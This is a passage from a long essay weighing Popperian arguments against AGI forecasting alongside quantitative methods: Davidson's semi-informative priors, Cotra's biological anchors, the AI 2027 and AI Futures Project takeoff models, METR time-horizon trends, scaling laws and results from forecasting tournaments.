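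Yarrow, a commenter on the forum, broadly agreed with the post and counts *The Beginning of Infinity* among his favourite books, but he treats Deutsch's arguments as "creative conjecture rather than settled truth". He had looked for academic philosophers who had seriously discussed the book and had not found many. Deutsch's theory of the mind is less well established than the logical point about future knowledge, and readers of the post could easily miss the difference.

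Another reader replied that Popper can't be right, because there are superforecasters, people who do unusually well in forecasting contests. Someone answered that no superforecaster has ever predicted the content of a new scientific discovery. Both claims could be true, because they concern different kinds of prediction. *AI 2027* mostly forecasts what AI systems will be able to do and how fast research will go, and it doesn't predict what the researchers will think of. A forecast that a program will outperform the best human programmers by a certain date may be wrong, but it isn't contradictory.

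A defender of the post could strengthen its argument by saying that no system can reach the predicted abilities until somebody has a certain idea. The date of the abilities would then depend on the date of the idea, which nobody can work out from a trend. This is a good objection, but it assumes that an idea is missing. Deutsch's reasons for thinking so come from his theory of how people create explanations, not from Popper's preface. Someone who thinks nothing essential is missing can accept everything Popper wrote about historicism and still forecast AGI.

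The post drew heavily on Brett Hall, who makes podcasts and videos about Deutsch's ideas. Not all of Popper's admirers go as far as Hall. Vaden Masrani quoted the same preface in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, to attack the view that people should put the very distant future first. But in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* he argues against Hall that it must be possible to predict some of what people do. For example, he can predict that his landlord will be upset if he stops paying rent. If Hall means that every such prediction will be wrong, his claim is paradoxical, because it is itself a prediction about people. Masrani also predicted that Hall would either rebut him or publicly change his mind. He could predict this without knowing what arguments Hall would come up with.

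Forecasts can also change what they predict. McDonough points out that capitalists could read in Marx's books what was supposed to bring capitalism down, and take steps to prevent it. Popper called this influence the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it. A famous forecast that AGI is close might bring it closer by attracting investors, or delay it by frightening governments. Forecasters can try to allow for this effect, but they can't calculate it the way astronomers calculate an eclipse.

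### "Not soon" is a prediction too

If nobody can predict when people will make a discovery, then nobody can predict that they won't make it next year. One reader of the forum post noticed this and said that if prediction is impossible in principle, nobody can be confident that superintelligence won't kill everyone. The post's writer predicts that AI won't cause long-term unemployment, that there will be no singularity, and that the future will probably be richer, healthier and safer but still recognisably human. All of these predictions depend on what people and machines will discover, so if *AI 2027* is prophecy, they seem to be prophecy too.

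It isn't clear what we should expect when we know nothing about when AGI will arrive. This is a problem for a Popperian, who might say, plausibly, that "not soon" needs no support because we should expect it unless somebody gives us a reason not to. Suppose we are sure only that AGI will arrive in the next 255 years. If we think each year equally likely, the chance that it comes in the first three is 3/255, or about 1.2%. But we could also divide the time into eight periods, each twice as long as the one before, so that the first lasts one year, the second two years and the last 128. If we think each period equally likely, the chance that it comes in the first three years is 2/8, or 25%.

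Both methods arguably treat the possibilities equally, but one makes early AGI about twenty times as likely as the other. To choose between them we need to know something about how discoveries happen, so people who say that nothing can be known about this can't justify the smaller number. Deutsch wouldn't use either method, since he objects to inventing probabilities of this kind. That means he has to withhold judgment on whether AGI will come soon, and can't call it unlikely.

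He does not think people should ignore dangers whose timing they can't predict. He told Walker that we should be working faster on defences against asteroids, and that we will regret it if one arrives from an unexpected direction before we have built the spaceships to deal with it. Nobody can calculate the odds of that, but he doesn't think we should wait. It would be strange to treat AGI differently, particularly for someone who thinks it could be a single idea away.

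Some of Deutsch's own statements about AGI are more consistent with his argument than others. When he said in his Cambridge talk that there was no sign AGI was imminent, he was describing the present, so he wasn't predicting anything. But his listeners would naturally have concluded that AGI was a long way off. That doesn't follow, since Rutherford saw no sign of nuclear power not long before it was developed.

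Deutsch's statement that AGI must wait for a theory of knowledge is a conditional prediction, which Popper allows, because it gives a precondition and no date. It also has the form of a scientific law, since laws forbid things. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the conservation of energy, which we can restate as "There is no perpetual motion machine". Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because they have tested that law in a great many ways, but nobody has yet tested Deutsch's argument about fixed objectives nearly so well.

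Deutsch's weakest claim is that programming creativity won't be difficult once people understand how it works. He is making a prediction about a theory that, according to him, nobody has. The theory might be short and easy to program, or it might need a computer larger than anyone can build. He can't know which, for the same reason that his forecaster in 1900 couldn't have known what a nuclear power station would cost.

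## What do modern forecasts assume about learning?

Two ways of dividing up the next 255 years gave chances of 1.2% and 25% for early AGI, so anyone estimating the chance has to assume something about how discoveries happen. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to assume as little as possible. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Once a year this person hears how much work and computing power people have put into AI, and that they still haven't built AGI. Davidson asks what chance this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

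### Counting failed years

Davidson starts with a puzzle from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If a person knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days, what probability should they give to it rising tomorrow? Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. The probability is then (N + 1)/(N + 2).

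With AGI, every trial so far has failed. After n failed years, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next year. Davidson lets the 2 vary, so the general formula is

chance of success next year = 1 / (n + a)

The chance of failing next year is therefore (n + a − 1)/(n + a), the chance of failing again the year after is (n + a)/(n + a + 1), and so on. When we multiply these fractions, nearly everything cancels, which leaves

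chance of success within m years = m / (n + m + a − 1)

If we count 64 failed years since 1956, Laplace's value of a = 2 gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, for the 16 years from 2020. Other choices give very different answers.

| First year counted | a | Chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2020 | Year when the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 2 | 20% | 2085 |
| 1956 | 100 | 8.9% | 2183 |
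| 1956 | 300 | 4.2% | 2383 |
| 2000 | 2 | 43% | 2041 |
| 2000 | 300 | 4.8% | 2339 |

The number a measures how hard the hermit expected AGI to be before anyone had tried. The chance of success is 1/a in the first year and 50% within the first a − 1 years. With a = 2, the hermit would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. Even Simon didn't predict a machine with the whole range of human abilities that soon. If the hermit had counted months instead of years, with a still at 2, the 91% would have become 99% for no good reason.

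The choice of starting year also reflects an opinion about discovery. Davidson considers 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then. Starting there assumes that earlier failures are almost no evidence, because researchers without fast enough computers could not have succeeded whatever their ideas. Davidson also tries 1650, roughly when philosophers began to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols, and 5000 BC, since people have always wanted to automate their work. Starting in 5000 BC with a = 300 gives a probability of only 0.2%, although he points out that a year of ancient history shouldn't count as much as a year of modern research.

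### Why one in 300?

Davidson chose a value for *a* by looking at how long other difficult projects had taken. He thought the best comparison was with ambitious technologies that a whole scientific field was trying to develop. He listed 11 that succeeded, after a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. To allow for this, he also tried a more cautious assumption, a 25% chance of success within the first century, which makes *a* about 300.

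Davidson made three other comparisons. First, inventions that transform work and society are so rare that AGI's yearly chance should have started below about 1 in 130. Second, scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies, and giving each a high chance would imply an implausible number of revolutions per decade, which suggested an upper limit of about 1 in 100. Third, AI Impacts had found that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak, and he settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 for *a*.

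The mathematical comparison has the best data, and it now shows how assuming a constant yearly chance can fail. If each open problem had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, we would expect about 0.3 of any 100 to be solved in six months. djbinder counted 32 solved in six months of 2026. The two lists contain different problems, so the comparison is rough, but the rate clearly jumped once AI systems could work on the problems.

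Davidson partly anticipated this by defining a trial in other ways. If each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers counts as a trial, a growing field goes through more trials each year, and his central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest system counts as a trial, it rises to 15%. He gave all three versions equal weight, assigned 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%. He considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

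These versions correspond to different theories of where discoveries come from. Ruth would choose computing power, and a historian of science might choose the work of researchers. Tomas would object to the very idea of a trial, because the sun rises each day for the same reason, but a year of research changes what people know and so what they try next. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an online summary of the report, also thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" whose probability bears on all the later ones, and called the method useless.

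Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic, but says his probabilities are reasonable degrees of belief for someone with very little evidence. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's. By then, someone who doesn't know how many steps are left has to allow for there being only one. Deutsch also allowed for this when he wrote that a single idea might be missing.

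The formula also bears on Deutsch's argument that sixty years of failure need a philosophical explanation. With a = 300, the hermit in 1956 would have given an 82% chance that researchers would still not have built AGI after 64 years. Those years of failure lower the estimated chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. So the failure is unsurprising if AGI is merely hard, and is weak evidence that AGI is still far away.

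Deutsch's own view is harder to put into the formula. If researchers have been working on the wrong question, then none of the 64 years was a real trial. With n = 0 and a = 300, the chance over 16 years of work on the right question is about 5%, slightly more than before. If nobody starts working on the right question, those 16 years contain no trials either, and the chance is zero. To choose between these answers, we need to know which research counts as an attempt to build AGI, and Ruth and Tomas disagree about that.

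### The computation in a brain

Davidson left out evidence about how close AI had come to its goal. His colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how close it was in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. By "transformative" she meant that AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, in a summary written with her feedback, says her method treats computation as a key bottleneck. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when someone could afford it.

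Cotra measures computation in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would match what a brain does. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up and learning a profession. This is Cotra's lowest estimate. For her highest, she added up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history and got about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

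Most of her other estimates assume that engineers train a neural network of roughly the brain's size by more or less the usual methods. The total computation then depends heavily on how long it takes to tell whether the network did well. This is almost immediate when the network guesses the next word, but it may take years when the network chooses a research problem. If a typical training example covers a year of experience instead of a second, training takes about 30 million times as much computation. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over her estimates and assigned 10% to the possibility that they were all much too low.

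Cotra also needed to estimate the price of computation. Davidson gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and $4.6 million for training GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020. At that price, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $15 million. Using Cotra's tentative projections, he supposes that computation might become a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and that somebody might then spend $100 billion on one training run. This would buy about 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is far more than a human lifetime's worth but still about 150 billion times too little to match evolution. Cotra also expected better algorithms to keep reducing the computation needed.

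Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. She had begun to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and that an AI able to automate research would already count as transformative. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of a 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives her date for "AI research parity" as early 2030. A company reaches parity when it would do better to dismiss all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. This milestone differs from the one in her report, so not all of the 22 years between 2030 and 2052 reflect a change of mind.

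### Would enough computation be enough?

Cotra's method assumes that known ways of training networks, with ordinary improvements, will produce the required abilities once engineers can afford enough computation. Deutsch would compare this to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough. If nobody knows how people create explanations, then knowing how many operations their brains perform doesn't tell us how to make a machine that can create them.

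Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, made much the same objection. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and AI systems may use computation as differently as they use power. He also argued that if the right algorithm is unknown, it might need far less computation than Cotra estimated, and somebody might find it tomorrow. Rejecting her assumption therefore makes the date more uncertain, but not necessarily later.

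The estimate based on evolution is the best answer to a strict Popperian, because evolution needed no theory of knowledge. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, but it gives a rough figure for a route that doesn't require a philosophical discovery. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation where Cotra worked, also used the report as a rough guide. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

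The lowest estimate has already proved too low. By 2022 companies had trained language models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but those models could not do everything an adult can. Cotra had given that estimate little weight, so its failure does little to undermine her forecast. It does show, as Yudkowsky argued, that matching the brain's total computation is not enough when the training method is different.

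Even among people who accept Cotra's method, different assumptions about learning can shift the predicted date of AGI by decades. Suppose the amount of useful computation that a project can afford doubles every two years. Multiplying the requirement by 1,000 then delays AGI by about 20 years, since ten doublings make a factor of roughly 1,000. Replacing one-second training examples with one-year examples delays it by about 50 years. Cotra's later view that short tasks might be enough made her forecast earlier, because training on shorter tasks requires less computation.

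Tomas has a more basic doubt, which we can also put into numbers. Cotra's original report gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Suppose Tomas thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI needs an idea that no amount of computation can replace, and he won't guess when somebody will have it. Then he can count on only half of Cotra's probability, which is 25% by 2052 and about 40% by 2100. The median moves past 2100 even though he isn't sure that Deutsch is right.

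### Research that speeds up research

Popper's admirers attacked *AI 2027* for predicting the growth of knowledge. Its central assumption is that AI can take over AI research and that each improvement will speed up the next. In the scenario, a company first automates most of its programming. By September 2027, the AIs doing its research make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team hadn't found good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

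Whether AI feedback leads to an intelligence explosion depends on which grows faster, the help AI gives to research or the difficulty of the remaining problems. Suppose people working alone need 12 months to double the efficiency of AI training, and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast because AI can help more. The next three doublings take 8 months, 5.3 months and 3.6 months, and even an endless series would take only three years in total. In practice, something such as electricity or computer chips would run out first. But if each doubling is also 1.5 times as hard to achieve as the last, they all take 12 months and there is no explosion.

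The authors now run a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and in August 2026 they published a simple version of their model. It concerns the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. If AI currently makes the engineers u times as fast, and the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months, then after t months the speed-up is

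1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that u − 1 was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. Estimates of the first number vary widely. The evaluation organisation METR had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to join its study. Anthropic's employees, who may have been too enthusiastic, estimated an average speed-up of 4 times.

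| Speed-up in mid-2026 | Months for u − 1 to double | Months until the speed-up is 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 | 21 |
| 4 times | 5 | 13 |
| 1.04 times | 5 | 44 |
| 2 times | 10 | 42 |

Using METR's lowest figure instead of Kokotajlo's makes the predicted date only about two years later, because exponential growth quickly offsets a lower starting point if it continues.

In the full model, the share of programming tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. The forecasters set its upper limit above 100% because they think a limit of exactly 100% would mean that people would always do some important tasks better, which they consider unrealistic. A Popperian who thinks that some programming takes real creativity would set the limit lower. If AI could never do more than 90% of the work, and people took as long as before over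 the remaining tenth, the work could never go more than 10 times faster. The automated coder would then arrive only after somebody had found the missing idea, rather than in 2028 or 2035.

The forecasters can reply that people have often named tasks that AI would never do and have usually been wrong. That argument is reasonable for programming, where a computer can test most of the work, but it is harder to apply to deciding what to work on. The model also includes "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments, as a quantity that rises with AI's general ability. Kokotajlo expects faster progress than Lifland once coding is automated, and AI Futures Project says the biggest reason is that he assumes research taste rises more steeply.

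Tomas would ask why research taste should follow the same trend as other abilities. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, but only on tasks whose results could be checked. On the untested proposals in *TASTE*, the newest models did no better than chance. If models don't get better at judging untested proposals, AI could make research much faster without taking it over.

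### How the authors changed their dates

Many newspapers reported that the AI 2027 authors had confidently predicted AGI for 2027 and then backed down. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* denies this. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The authors define AGI as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

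| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 by December | 2050 in July |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2021 the two men's forecasts were 31 years apart. Lifland was discounting the views of people in AI safety because he thought that people who expected AGI soon were more likely to join the field. His forecast moved closer to the other man's after AI models did much better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In 2025 both men moved their forecasts to later dates, partly because Lifland and his colleagues corrected their forecasting model and progress looked slower than in the scenario.

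AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts earlier. METR measures the length of programming task, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from every 5.5 months to every 4. He had also required an automated coder to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he reduced the task length to one year because a new model had impressed him. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

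By August the forecasters judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Three ways of dating the automated coder, based on speed-up, company revenue and the length of tasks, gave similar answers, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the forecasters admit that they may have been unconsciously biased when they chose the numbers, and the agreement can't confirm that AI can learn to do the whole job, because all three methods assume it.

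None of these revisions concerned that assumption. The forecasters changed their minds about how fast AI was improving and how good it had to be, and the dates moved by a few years each time. They write down what they expect and then list their mistakes, such as the prediction that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. This helps answer an objection a Popperian could make, that a forecast with movable dates is hard to refute. The model gave a 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030, but one forecaster reduced this to 60% because he thought the model was too confident. All the forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

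### What the laboratories measured

Companies that build AI can look for this feedback in their own work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for each day of human work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

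OpenAI doesn't take this to mean that research was going about four times as fast. It says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate become bottlenecks. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They also still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Setting priorities, judging ideas and planning are much the same abilities that Tomas says are missing.

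OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that by October agents were completing, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing complex code for running finished models. Those failures were in programming rather than philosophy, so the difficulty of a task for AI doesn't simply follow how much creativity a Popperian would say it needs.

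Google DeepMind gave a less dramatic account in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress in AI. Its internal measure of ability had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

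People use "recursive self-improvement" loosely, which makes the two statements easier to reconcile. In that article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next system. AI can help a great deal with debugging, and a company can release models more often, without the models' abilities growing any faster. The feedback in *AI 2027* requires abilities to grow faster *because* AI is doing the research, and Google's October figures don't show this.

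Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster growth on three of four general measures of AI's ability. Two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, fitted the data best, and the change seemed to come from the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Steady feedback would more likely produce a curve that kept bending upwards. A single increase in the growth rate after a new method looks more like the result of an idea. But people had the idea and ordinary training made it work, so Ruth and Tomas could each cite it as evidence for their own view.

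Greenblatt's forecasts separate these possibilities better than most. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed at half of some programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. According to the summary of his post, he thinks that not much of today's AI research straightforwardly fits this description, though companies might find ways to make more of it fit. He still raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 30%. A forecaster can therefore accept much of what Tomas says about ideas and checking and still expect AGI fairly soon.

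### Whose knowledge?

These three forecasts all make assumptions about learning, but about different learners. Davidson's formula is about the people doing the research. He could also use it to forecast a cure for a disease, and he doesn't have to say how an AGI would learn. Cotra's estimates are mostly about the machine and how much experience it would need to do what a person does. *AI 2027* needs assumptions about both, because its machines become the researchers.

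A forecast's assumptions about learning affect which evidence should change it. If an AI system began to find important problems that people had overlooked, Kokotajlo would have a good reason to expect faster progress, and Tomas would have to reconsider whether an idea was missing. But Davidson's hermit would learn only that another year had passed without AGI, and would slightly lower the chance of AGI the following year.

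A forecaster who averages other people's predicted dates to avoid making assumptions about learning still relies on theirs, weighted by how many people hold each one.

But a forecaster can make an assumption about discovery without a theory of knowledge. Davidson got his 300 from a list of 11 technologies and some cautious guesses, without deciding whether Popper was right about induction. With that value, his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 is between 4% and 5% whether he starts counting in 1956 or in 2000. With Laplace's value, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from 20% to 43%.

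## How have forecasts fared with and without a theory of intelligence?

Nobody can score Davidson's estimate for 2036 yet, but enough shorter-term forecasts about AI have reached their target dates for us to compare the methods behind them. Some forecasters extended a trend, as Ruth does. Others used their judgement without adopting any view of what intelligence is. A few started from a theory of intelligence and worked out which tasks should be difficult for a certain kind of machine.

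### Measuring tasks in human hours

The best-known trend in AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff pay skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, then take the geometric mean of the successful times. A task that took one person an hour and another four hours therefore counts as a two-hour task. Each model attempts every task six times. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

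METR's staff then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the model's time horizon, and k measures how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, that chance is 50% whatever k is. If H is one hour and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

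METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that doubling may have sped up to every four months in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

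If Ruth had extended the trend by 20 months in March 2025, doubling every seven months would have taken the horizon from 50 minutes to about 6 hours, and doubling every four months would have taken it to about 27 hours. The second figure is almost exactly what METR found, though that is partly luck, because METR changed the tasks in the meantime. Ruth would also have had no good way to choose between the two rates from the chart.

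METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours, or do anything a person can do in that time. The people METR pays to do the tasks know no more about each project than a new employee would, so someone familiar with the work would usually be faster. Real jobs are also messier than the tasks, and models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when the check is automatic. Even on the tasks themselves, the 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third.

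By May 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November tasks are longer, but Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of their human completion times are estimates.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts together and the trend's slope doesn't change.

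The meaning of a doubling in time horizon is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length made little difference to how hard AI found it. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a straight line on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean that ability is growing steadily.

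### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

Engineers have a more precise kind of trend in scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss, the score for guessing the next word, to the computation C used in training:

L(C) = a C⁻ᵇ + c

Researchers find a, b and c by fitting the curve to small models. The number c is the loss that would remain however much computation they used. If b is 0.05, using ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the loss above c.

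OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that engineers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss before training finished, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. They also predicted how it would do on one set of programming problems. But another test asked models to judge from the odds whether a bet had been worth taking, regardless of whether the gambler won or lost. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on this test, yet GPT-4 did very well.

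Abilities are harder to predict than loss partly because loss averages over every word, while a task may require a series of steps to all go right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes ten steps about 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes them about 82% of the time. A smooth improvement in the steps then looks like a sudden jump in the ability, and an engineer who knew only the average loss wouldn't know which abilities were about to jump.

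A scaling law doesn't give dates either, because it relates loss to computation, not time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The change is consistent with a scaling law, since companies may have used more computation or used it better. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend by date would have greatly underestimated the later fall in loss.

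### What reason does an unexplained trend give?

Tomas would say that none of these curves gives Ruth any reason to expect the next point. METR's staff chose an exponential curve because it fitted the points up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and they have seen no sign of growth slowing. A Popperian will be reminded of Hume's argument that bread having always nourished people so far is no reason to expect that it will continue to.

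A good record can't refute that objection, which is about the reasons for a forecast, not its results. The boy with the helium balloon could also have had a good record after ten take-offs. But in AI, forecasters who extended unexplained trends have done rather well, and some who added an explanation did worse. This counts against a more practical claim that people often draw from the objection, that forecasters who extend unexplained trends will do badly.

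For example, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Companies were about to do much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards successful attempts. He thought this might lead to an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. By contrast, early in 2026 *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and the post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

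A Popperian could fairly say that these were rough guesses about budgets, not good explanations. Nobody had a theory that implied the size of the effect, so the size was easy to vary.

Small adjustments to a forecast can be difficult to score. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster than the trend. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so we can't tell whether she was right in January or in March.

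Explanations have been more useful for working out where a trend applies. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can use reinforcement learning most easily. If that is the cause, we should expect less progress on work that nobody can check quickly.

Some results from November 2026 fit this. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its researchers could use, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

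The tasks AI can reliably complete in real work may be much shorter than estimates based on METR's chart imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' own data to estimate the length of real task that AI completes 80% of the time. Faisal reports his estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's chart to the same models were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is crude because the longer estimates come from a general index of ability, not METR's tasks, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But errors of that kind would have to be enormous to remove the gap.

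This supports what Tomas said at the start about Ruth's chart. Her trend was reliable for tasks like those on the chart, but she had no good reason to read it as a trend in general ability. Tomas can't assume, though, that judgement will stay out of machines' reach. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

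### Superforecasters and AI experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

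| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters were more surprised than the experts, though both groups were surprised. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, and neither generally underestimates new technology. For example, the superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

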